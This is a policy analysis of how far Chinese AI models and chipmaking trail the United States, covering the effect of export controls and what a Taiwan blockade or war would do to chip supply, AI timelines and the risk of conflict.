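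The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. These results come from narrow tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that the gap was larger elsewhere in its tests, and suspects that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest.

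In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that "rattled" Washington, Wall Street and Silicon Valley, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. AISI tested the model with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models in preliminary cyber tests. Kimi K3 may therefore have narrowed the gap in general use but not in cyber capabilities, one of the areas that most worry governments.

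Ratings by ordinary users show the smallest gap. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which in March 2026 put the best American model at 1,503 points on a ranking of people's preferences and the best Chinese model at 1,464. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 39-point difference means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. But many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two strong models is better.

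All these measures leave out models that developers have not released. If American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are, the true lag is longer than measured.

### Why the lag is so short

Suppose that the compute behind the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, somewhat faster than the fourfold rate that Sastry and colleagues found for notable models. If the best Chinese run always has a fifth of the compute of the best American one, China should reach today's American level in a year:

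lag in months = 12 × log(deficit) / log(annual growth) = 12 × log 5 / log 5 = 12

Yet open-weight models trail by about four months. If compute grows fivefold a year, a four-month lag would imply a compute deficit of a factor of 5^(4/12), or about 1.7. The national gap appears much larger, because the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022.

Part of the answer is efficiency. The formula leaves out better algorithms. A Chinese developer that trains its model later can use the newer methods, so the annual growth in the formula should be the growth in compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With compute still growing fivefold, the lag becomes:

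| Compute deficit | No gain in efficiency | Fourfold gain a year | 20-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 12.0 months | 6.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 16 times | 20.7 months | 11.1 months | 7.2 months |

The fourfold figure is Amodei's guess. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the data are averaged. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. For a fivefold deficit, that range implies a lag of anywhere from 2.8 to 8.4 months, so efficiency could explain all of the puzzle or only part of it.

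Epoch AI gives reasons for caution about all such estimates. Changing some of their assumptions can shift the result almost tenfold. Much of the gain may also come from better training data, or from methods that help large training runs more than small ones. A country with fewer chips would benefit less from those methods.

Another explanation is *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and so avoids some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying without permission on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its control, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese entities doing this. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of it. The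 Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded.

According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about six and a half months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. But the table shows that if efficiency improved 20-fold a year, a 16-fold deficit would produce a lag of about seven months without any distillation. Distillation and faster efficiency gains are also hard to separate, because a distilled model looks like a gain in efficiency.

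The Decoder cites Kimi K3's poor cyber results as support for the distillation charge. This would make sense if American developers' restrictions on cyber requests left less to copy in that area. But the evidence is weak, because AISI found other Chinese models only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, about the same as their overall lag.

Rented compute shortens China's lag by less than its size suggests, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute deficit. Having 60 percent more compute shortens the lag by 3.5 months if only compute is growing, and by less than two months if efficiency also improves fourfold a year. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data. One of its readers disagrees and seems to be right, since the heavy data traffic in training passes between chips in the same building.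 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, they must have rented or smuggled the chips.

A training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. ChinaTalk's companion article estimates that China uses the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s for training, less than 5 percent of its total. In a single cluster, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, but several developers share them. American chips are spread out too, and Epoch AI finds that leading AI developers don't use most of the world's AI compute. The gap between the two countries' largest training runs can therefore be much smaller than the gap between their chip stocks.

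A Chinese developer that saves its scarce chips for one good model has fewer for research and for serving customers, which a comparison of the best models doesn't show. Chan told a House committee that limited access to compute and capital is one reason Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wider use and robots. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops* that Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign competitors, so low revenue doesn't prove that they lack chips.

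Together, these factors are more than enough to explain a four-month lag, and the data can't show how much each contributes. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency fourfold, the 12-month lead that Anthropic wants as a minimum requires 20 times China's training compute, and a 24-month lead requires 400 times. Even very effective controls would therefore probably keep China months behind rather than years.

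### What Chinese factories can make

China's chip industry is further behind than its models. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips (up from 800,000 in 2025) and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much slower. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much compute. The Institute for Progress figure of 1 to 2 percent, which Feith also cites, is lower partly because it compares Huawei with all American production.

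SMIC makes the processors for the Ascend 950 without EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that 26 percent of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

Memory limits Huawei's output even more at present, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already concluded. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips for 2026 by their memory:

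- 750,000 use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity.
- 510,000 use high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the American ban of December 2024 or smuggled in later.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 also contained processors from TSMC. So the rise in Huawei's production is a poor measure of self-sufficiency.

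If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. This assumes the memory maker CXMT raises monthly production from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, and by that measure Huawei's output would reach about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still fewer than Nvidia makes in 2026.

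Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. It planned to ship systems of 8,192 chips in late 2026, but chips far apart in such a system have to share slower connections. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips, roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. Its V4 model, from April 2026, did use Ascends for some training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei didn't specify which stage, and that pre-training, the first stage, takes far more compute than the later ones. DeepSeek plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027, which will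 be a better test of the chips.

### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls pushed China to build its chip industry faster than it otherwise would have. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that faster Chinese chip production correlates strongly with tighter American controls, and that scarcity drove developers to use chips more efficiently. Huawei's growth is some direct evidence for the critics' view. It overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new compute after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

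But China was working towards self-sufficiency well before October 2022. The Big Fund dates from 2014, and Huawei released the software for its AI chips in 2018, a year before Washington put the company on the Entity List. Beijing's rules have also created demand for Chinese chips. Semiconductor Engineering describes a mandate that half the chips in data centres must be Chinese, and expects it to survive any American decision to allow more sales. These rules are partly a response to the controls, since Beijing might have been less strict if it had trusted the American supply.

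Controls on finished chips probably speed up Chinese self-sufficiency by sending customers to Huawei, as Huang argues. But restrictions on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory slow it, because Huawei can't fill extra orders for chips that its suppliers are unable to make. At present, shortages of tools and memory limit Huawei's output more than a lack of customers does. The claim that the controls as a whole have backfired is therefore unconvincing so far, but it could look stronger in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers succeed.

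No study can measure the net effect of the controls, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the first controls and set off a worldwide boom in AI spending, so comparing the years before and after October 2022 mixes the effects of the boom with those of the controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. The ratio between the two countries' shares of compute is roughly the same. Much of the gap in compute might therefore exist even without controls, because American companies spend more. But Chinese companies may also be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

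The interruption of H20 sales in the spring of 2025 comes closest to an experiment on the controls' effects. While it lasted, smugglers brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. Beijing discouraged purchases after Washington allowed them again, so we don't know whether Chinese buyers would otherwise have returned to Nvidia.

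Stockpiles also delay the controls' effects. By the time the United States banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks from foreign suppliers, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei could keep making chips with that memory for about two years, so 2027 will be the first year in which the ban fully affects its production.

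## What a blockade or war over Taiwan would do to chip supply

A blockade or war over Taiwan would cut off almost everyone from advanced chips at once, whereas China has spent four years coping with a partial loss. Finished AI chips are small and valuable, so they leave the island mostly by air, while the fuel that powers the factories arrives by sea. How soon the supply would fail depends on which routes China closes and for how long.

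### Quarantine

Most ships and planes would still get through a quarantine, so Taiwan's chip factories would probably keep running. In one scenario in the German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan*, China quarantines the main ports during a conflict of several weeks, and American warships escort commercial vessels through without incident. According to Bloomberg Economics (2026), China might also make aircraft disclose their cargo or land in China for inspection. That could delay AI chips in particular, because a few cargo flights can carry many of them.

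Natural gas would probably run short first. Taiwan keeps about 11 days' worth in reserve. If Chinese inspectors turned back one gas tanker in three, and Taiwan did not replace the lost gas or cut its use, the reserve would last 33 days. If they turned back one in ten, it would last 110 days. That would leave time to negotiate or burn more coal.

A quarantine would also cost the world fairly little. In Bloomberg Economics' closest scenario to a quarantine, tensions rise without a major crisis, and first-year output falls by 0.6 percent in China and 0.2 percent in the United States. Bloomberg Economics considers this the most likely of its five scenarios.

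### Blockade

In a full blockade, exports would stop on the first day. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks. But a confidential 2022 industry study estimated that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to last several months, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*.

Gas would again be the first problem on the island. It produced 50.6 percent of Taiwan's electricity in early 2026, and coal produced 31.2 percent, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN. The gas reserve is small because the import terminals have too little capacity, and China could attack the terminals.

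Losing the gas wouldn't necessarily stop the chip factories. About 40 percent of Taiwan's coal plants are usually idle, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint. If they all ran, coal's contribution could rise from 31 to about 52 percent of normal electricity, and Taiwan would have roughly 70 percent of its usual supply while the coal lasted. TSMC uses almost 10 percent of that usual supply, so the government could keep the company's factories running by rationing everyone else, though that would be hard on a population under blockade. Chipmaking also needs very steady power. During the island-wide outages of 2021, TSMC suffered voltage drops and had to use backup generators, according to Miller in *Usines de puces électroniques*.

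Chemicals, gases and spare parts would run out at different times. Taiwan imports its lithography machines and many of the parts that keep them working, so a single missing component could stop a production line even if it still had power. Outsiders can't say how long the stocks would last. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* notes that crucial data on the chip supply chain isn't public.

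Bloomberg Economics thinks that if Taiwan's chip factories survived a blockade but stood idle for lack of materials, exports could take months to restart after it ended. It models a year-long blockade but expects somebody would break or lift it much sooner.

### What the Hormuz closure tested

The war with Iran put some of Taiwan's gas imports at risk, as a blockade would. The Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan’s energy resilience* reports that Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied natural gas before the war. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* described the closure as "days away from crippling" Taiwan's chip industry.

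That didn't happen. On 3 March 2026 the economy minister had already ruled out power rationing, saying Taiwan had found other cargoes for the second half of the month and had backup generators that didn't need gas (Shan and Khan, 2026, *No power rationing required*). In June the state energy company CPC expected Qatari gas to return from early September, and only if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). Yet supply was still stable in late July, when the fighting had spread to the Red Sea and the government brought forward its winter fuel planning (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*).

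Helium, which cools wafers and chipmaking tools, was another worry, because Qatar makes about a third of the world's supply. Miller warned that changing supplier takes months of requalification, but some Taiwanese companies began buying more expensive American helium. A fund manager told Barron's that chipmakers might delay chips for phones and computers before AI chips. If so, AI developers would be among the last customers affected by a mild shortage.

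Taiwan's economy ministry rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an energy disruption in Taiwan could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). The events of 2026 only partly support the ministry. Taiwan showed that it can replace a big gas supplier if it pays more, but the replacement gas came by ship, and a blockade would stop those ships too.

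### Invasion

An invasion would threaten the factories. Most are in and around Hsinchu, which Mickle reports is beside the beaches best suited to a landing. Even if China tried to spare the factories, cyberattacks or cut cables could leave them without power, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output of advanced electronics outside China would fall by 75 percent in a war and 60 percent in a blockade.

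A blockade and a war would differ most in recovery time, because a blockade leaves the machines in place, while replacing a destroyed factory takes years. China might also capture the factories intact. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, consider a takeover in which Beijing controls a working chip industry and can decide who gets its products. They think an embargo by an American-led group of countries, or damage from fighting, would disrupt supply more than the pandemic did. Beijing would struggle to keep the factories running without foreign parts and engineers, so a working industry under its control seems much less likely than a long shutdown.

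### What the loss estimates measure

Published estimates range from about $2 trillion to more than $10 trillion:

| Estimate | Event | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry study, 2022 | loss of Taiwan's chips | −11% | −16% | not reported |
| Rhodium Group, 2022 | blockade | not estimated | not estimated | over $2 trillion of activity at risk |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | war | not compared here | −16.7% | −10.2% |
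| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | war | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | blockade for a year | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |

The percentages are losses of economic output, and Bloomberg's are for the first year. The 2024 figures come from The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* and USIP's *Costly Conflict*.

Rhodium's figure is smaller largely because it measures revenue and trade at risk rather than lost output. It combines about $1.6 trillion in revenue that companies could lose for lack of Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade and $270 billion of trade with China that would lose its bank financing. Rhodium says the total isn't an estimate of GDP losses. The total also leaves out sanctions, fighting and most knock-on effects.

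Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent for older ones. In its blockade scenario, production in the industries that use these chips falls by about the same percentages, which also reduces output at their suppliers. Steel output falls if carmakers stop buying, for example. Its war scenario adds an end to US-China trade, damage to shipping and a financial shock. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15 percent of world output. The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on how well companies could manage with the chips they still got.

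The industry study's estimate of the American loss is larger than Bloomberg's estimate for a war, even though the study covers only the loss of Taiwan's chips. It may have assumed that companies could find fewer substitutes. The consulting firm McKinsey wrote the study for the Semiconductor Industry Association, and the full method isn't public. American chipmakers were seeking government subsidies in 2022, so they had an interest in a high estimate. Still, the study was confidential, and Mickle's account suggests that it changed few companies' purchasing.

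China's loss in Bloomberg's war scenario fell from 16.7 to 11 percent between the two editions. The later edition assumes that China would keep its own chips for its factories instead of exporting them, which probably explains part of the drop.

Bloomberg's figures may be too low for today's economy because they use trade data from 2022, before most of the AI boom. Bloomberg also warns that a crash in AI stocks could add to the damage. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that markets would react to a conflict at once, with slower effects on the rest of the economy. An AI company that pays for data centres with borrowed money could therefore be in trouble before any of its chip deliveries failed to arrive.

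Governments can't do much to cushion the loss. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) points out that chips are hard to stockpile, and hard to substitute because a company that switches to another chip has to change its software and certify the product again. The International Energy Agency released 400 million barrels of oil during the Hormuz closure, but no such reserve exists for chips.

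### What would happen to the chips already installed

AI chips keep working when deliveries stop. Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI compute and would normally add 2 units in the next year. If a blockade stops nine-tenths of new supply, only 0.2 units arrive:

- normal year: 1 + 2 = 3
- year with the cut-off: 1 + 0.2 = 1.2

After a year of a cut-off, the world would have 40 percent of the compute it expected, but 20 percent more than it started with. Some chips would also fail, but if 5 percent did so during the year, the total would still be up about 15 percent. The total would shrink only if failures exceeded new deliveries, so a cut-off would slow growth well before it reduced capability.

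Growth that fast is realistic, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's output in 2026 alone exceeds the world's earlier stock. A loss of nine-tenths is also plausible for AI chips. Bloomberg puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge capacity at only 62 percent, but many chips made elsewhere still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

Developers would then have to choose between using their chips to serve customers and using them for research. They could keep training larger models for a while by taking chips from the services that earn their money, so the first visible effects of a blockade might be higher prices and usage limits for those services.

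### Arizona and packaging

TSMC already makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and plans 3-nanometre production there in 2027. Early in 2025 it promised to spend another $100 billion and build four more factories by 2028. By February 2026 it had agreed to buy land for at least five more factories, according to Mickle.

These plans look large compared with America's current chip industry but small compared with Taiwan's. According to industry figures cited by Mickle, the United States will spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and still have only 10 percent of world production, about the same as in 2020. American-made chips cost over 25 percent more. They are also about a generation behind, because Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its best technology on the island first.

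Packaging is the more immediate gap. In October 2025, Jensen Huang celebrated Nvidia's first American-made AI chip in Arizona, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. That month the American company Amkor began building a packaging plant nearby, with production planned for early 2028. Until plants like this open, chips made in Arizona could pile up unfinished during a blockade.

American companies are becoming more dependent on Taiwan. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company planned to spend about $150 billion a year there, up from $10 billion to $15 billion five years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Telegraph India.

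### Who would lose more

China's economy would lose more than America's in every estimate that covers both. Its factories turn Taiwanese chips into phones, computers and cars, and its trade also passes through the strait. A third of China's imports took that route in 2024, according to IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Moving goods from Guangzhou to Tianjin by land can cost three times as much as by sea.

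America would lose far more AI growth than China, because it buys most of the new chips. China would not necessarily catch up, because its developers would lose the foreign chips they buy or smuggle, and probably the ones they rent abroad. They would still have the chips Huawei could make.

A rough comparison uses the earlier estimates, again in H100-equivalents. The United States has about 14 million, if its 72 percent share applies to the world total of 20 million. China has about 2.8 million, of which 1 million are rented. Suppose the American stock would normally triple in a year and a war stops nine-tenths of that growth, while China loses its rented chips and all imports:

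| | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14 million | 2.8 million | about 5 times |
| A year later, Huawei unaffected | 16.8 million | 2.7 million | about 6 times |
| A year later, Huawei's output halved | 16.8 million | 2.3 million | about 7 times |

America would end the year with 25 million fewer than it expected, yet its advantage over China would grow slightly. If the November 2026 rule has already ended the rentals, the advantage would start at nearly 8 times and fall to about 6. In either case, a year without Taiwan's chips wouldn't give China the lead.

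A long cut-off could leave America with less new AI computing power than China. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or four to six times the 2.8 million a year that America would get in this example. That case assumes progress that a war might prevent, since Huawei's suppliers still need foreign tools and parts. America would also have time to expand chip production in Arizona and order more from Intel and Samsung. Which country had more new computing power would then depend on which rebuilt its supply faster.

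### Effects on AI timelines

Most forecasts of advanced AI leave out a war over Taiwan or treat it as a result of the AI race. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, argues that a war could easily come before advanced AI and for reasons unrelated to the race. It cites a prediction market's estimate of about a 37 percent chance of an invasion before 2030. Such markets sometimes have few traders, and the post describes the same site's figure for 2027 as probably a bit high.

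The post also cites two very different estimates of the damage. In one, other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In the other, world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

Replacing TSMC's output would probably take more than twenty months. The company announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began production there more than four years later, in peacetime and with its own engineers. Rivals might match its technology sooner, but they would still have to build the factories. Replacement would probably take less than fifteen years, since 38 percent of cutting-edge capacity is outside Taiwan by Bloomberg's count. It could take that long if the war also wrecked chipmaking in South Korea, Japan or the United States, or the supply of chipmaking tools.

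The earlier illustration can turn a cut-off into a delay. If nine-tenths of supply stops for 20 months and then returns to its old rate, the world reaches any later level of compute 18 months late:

0.9 × 20 = 18

AI progress would probably be delayed by less than compute growth. At the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for compute and fourfold for algorithmic efficiency, compute accounts for about 54 percent of their combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving at the same pace, an 18-month halt in compute growth would delay a given capability by about ten months. The delay would be longer because researchers also need chips to find better algorithms, but companies could shorten it by moving chips from serving customers to training models. A blockade of a few months might hardly delay the best models, but losing the factories could delay them by several years.

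### Effects on catastrophic risk

A delay might make AI safer by giving researchers more time. But a war could also bring secret military projects and attacks on data centres, and leave little chance of cooperation on safety.

An amateur forecaster with a strong record estimated on a forum in 2025 that an invasion of Taiwan would add 1.5 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The forecaster attributed 0.9 points to nuclear war and the other 0.6 to AI and biological disasters that the United States and China might otherwise have prevented together.

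The two parts don't seem to measure the same thing. The nuclear figure appears to include the chance that an invasion happens at all, about 29 percent, multiplied by a 62 percent chance that America joins in and a 5 percent chance that the war then turns nuclear:

0.29 × 0.62 × 0.05 ≈ 0.9 percent

The figure for AI and biology is conditional on an invasion. If the nuclear figure were too, it would be 0.62 × 0.05, or 3.1 percent, and an invasion would add about 3.7 percentage points in total. Most of the result depends on the 5 percent, which is the forecaster's own guess.

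The estimate also leaves out the disruption to chip supply, which several readers called the most important effect of an invasion. Some thought that delaying AI development by a couple of years might reduce the risk from AI. To offset the 3.7 percentage points of risk from the war, the delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by at least as much. In a 2023 survey by Karger and colleagues, specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at 12 percent, so the delay would have to remove almost a third of that risk. Forecasters with good records put the chance at only 2 percent, so by their figure even eliminating the risk from AI wouldn't offset the risk from the war.

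## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips deters war or invites it

In a war over Taiwan, China would lose chips it still needs, but the United States would lose far more of the chips that run AI. Beijing could therefore see Taiwan's chip industry as a reason to leave the island alone or to attack it. People who think the industry protects Taiwan call it a "silicon shield". McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, notes that Taiwanese leaders sometimes use the term to claim that China wouldn't dare to invade and that the United States would have to come to Taiwan's aid. Others fear that the industry invites an attack, because China might want to capture the foundries or stop the United States from getting their chips.

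American policy affects these four mechanisms differently. The table covers export controls and reshoring, the policy of moving chip production to the United States.

| Mechanism | Risk of war | Effect of export controls | Effect of reshoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| China fears losing chips | lower | weaken it, because China has less left to lose | little |
| China hopes to capture the foundries | higher | chip controls make the foundries more tempting, tool controls make them harder to run | weakens it slowly, as more of the best technology leaves the island |
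| China hopes to deny chips to the United States | higher | strengthen it, because China would lose less itself | adds urgency at first, then weakens it |
| The United States defends Taiwan because it needs the chips | lower | strengthen it somewhat, if the American lead in AI depends on chips | weakens it once American plants can do without Taiwan |

China would lose less from a war that cut off Taiwan's chips than it would have before the US export controls of October 2022, but it would still lose a lot. The controls cover AI chips and some designs, while Chinese factories still put ordinary Taiwanese processors into phones and cars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, from 2023, puts China's chip imports from all countries at over $400 billion.

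Some American officials have worried more that China could capture Taiwan's chip industry. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, warned in 2021 that if China absorbed Taiwan, the United States might go from two generations ahead in chips to two generations behind.

More recently, analysts have considered whether China might attack Taiwan to deny chips to the United States. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that the export controls have cut China off from Taiwan's best chips while American developers depend on them more than ever, so shutting down the foundries could now help China catch up. They doubt that the United States can do without Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Reshoring might therefore give Beijing a reason to attack sooner, since an attack would slow American AI a great deal now and much less in ten years.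 President Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the world's chipmaking by 2029, but the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants can make much difference so soon, partly because they lack workers and water.

People disagree about how reshoring chip production affects America's willingness to fight. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, expect a country that makes its own chips to be less willing to defend Taiwan. Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, fears that TSMC's investment in Arizona will draw the United States into a war by giving it a bigger stake in the company. He thinks protecting TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify American intervention. Both predictions about reshoring could come true at different times. Each new American plant adds to what the United States would lose in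 a war over Taiwan until chips made in Arizona no longer have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

### A worked example

Suppose a war would cost China 40 units of chip access if there were no export controls. With controls, China has already lost 30 of these units, so a war would cost it only the other 10. The war would cost the United States 100 units in either case, and Beijing values each unit that America loses at 0.2 of a unit of its own. The net incentive that chips give Beijing to attack is then

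without controls: 0.2 × 100 − 40 = −20

with controls: 0.2 × 100 − 10 = +10

In this example, chips discourage an attack when there are no controls and encourage one when there are, although the United States loses the same amount in both cases. The calculation includes only China's fear of losing chips and its wish to deny them to the United States. Capturing the foundries would add their value to China multiplied by the chance of getting them to work. If they were worth 60 units and had a 5 percent chance of working, this would add 3 units.

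The result depends heavily on the assumption that Beijing values an American unit at 0.2, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can know the real figure. Chips encourage an attack if that value is above 0.4 without controls, or above 0.1 with them. A leader who cares only about China's own prosperity would put it near zero, but one who thinks AI will decide which country dominates the other might put it much higher.

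The estimates of China's potential loss, 40 units without controls and 10 with them, are also debatable. Controls might well remove three-quarters of the loss if the units counted only AI chips, but most of the chips China's economy uses are other kinds. The last row of the table assumes that controls remove only 5 of the 40 units.

| China's own loss in a war | American losses valued at 0 | Valued at 0.2 | Valued at 0.5 |
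|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no controls) | −40 | −20 | +10 |
| 10 (controls remove most of the loss) | −10 | +10 | +40 |
| 35 (controls remove little of the loss) | −35 | −15 | +15 |

If the last row is the most accurate, Beijing's beliefs about AI affect the incentive much more than the controls do. Raising the value of an American unit from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 30 units to the incentive, while the controls add 5.

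All of this may be small compared with Beijing's other reasons to fight or not to fight. Suppose it values unification at 1,000 units, thinks it has a 40 percent chance of winning, and expects the rest of the war (the dead, the sanctions, the lost trade) to cost 500:

0.4 × 1,000 − 500 = −100

Adding the chips makes China's expected payoff from war −120 without controls and −90 with them, so China keeps the peace in both cases. Even in the version where controls remove most of China's loss, they add only 30 units, the same as raising the chance of winning by three percentage points, and no general can estimate his chances that precisely. With these numbers, the controls turn peace into war only if Beijing puts its chance of winning between 49 and 52 percent.

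The numbers are invented, but published estimates give some idea of the scale. McCallion cites a 2016 RAND study, which estimated that a year of severe war with the United States would cost China 25 to 35 percent of its economic output and the United States 5 to 10 percent. He concludes that a chip shortage would do far less damage. But the 2022 industry study put China's loss from Taiwan's chips alone at 16 percent, about half the loss RAND estimated for the war. Even if that figure is too high, losing the chips would be a substantial part of the economic cost of war. American controls have already removed a much smaller part of that cost.

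### What leaders expect from trade

The example compares losses at a single moment, but leaders also think about what they will be able to buy in ten years. Pham and Scholten discuss the "trade-expectations theory" of the political scientist Dale Copeland, who argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. A country that relies on imports and thinks it will soon lose them may decide to fight while it still can. The classic case is Japan, which depended on American oil, lost it in the summer of 1941, and within months went to war and seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia.

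Under this theory, therefore, a country that needs trade has reason to avoid war while it expects the trade to continue, but becomes dangerous when it expects to lose it. By this reasoning, the October 2022 controls were dangerous because China still relied on foreign chips. The H200 sales should have reassured Beijing until the November 2026 rule on rented chips gave it new reason to worry. Ken Griffin's warning about "playing with fire" expresses roughly the same idea, as does a Chinese economist's 2022 remark, quoted by McCallion, that "we must seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia.

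Copeland's theory and the silicon shield lead to different conclusions about Chinese self-sufficiency in chips. If fear of losing chips restrains Beijing, a China that makes its own is more dangerous. On Copeland's theory, such a China would have no reason to fight over chips, and the risky period is before it becomes self-sufficient.

*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) reviews several statistical studies of trade and war, and their results are mixed. Barbieri looked at Europe from 1870 to 1938 and found that low or moderate economic dependence sometimes went with fewer military conflicts, while high dependence could go with more. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig studied 1950 to 2000 and found fewer military disputes between countries that traded more with each other, but more disputes when one of them traded more with the rest of the world. Oneal and Russett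 found that trade reduces conflict. If the Martin result applied to China and the United States, controls that pushed China towards other suppliers would be bad both because they reduced trade between the two countries and because they increased China's trade with others. But all of these findings are correlations, and countries that expect to fight may cut their trade beforehand.

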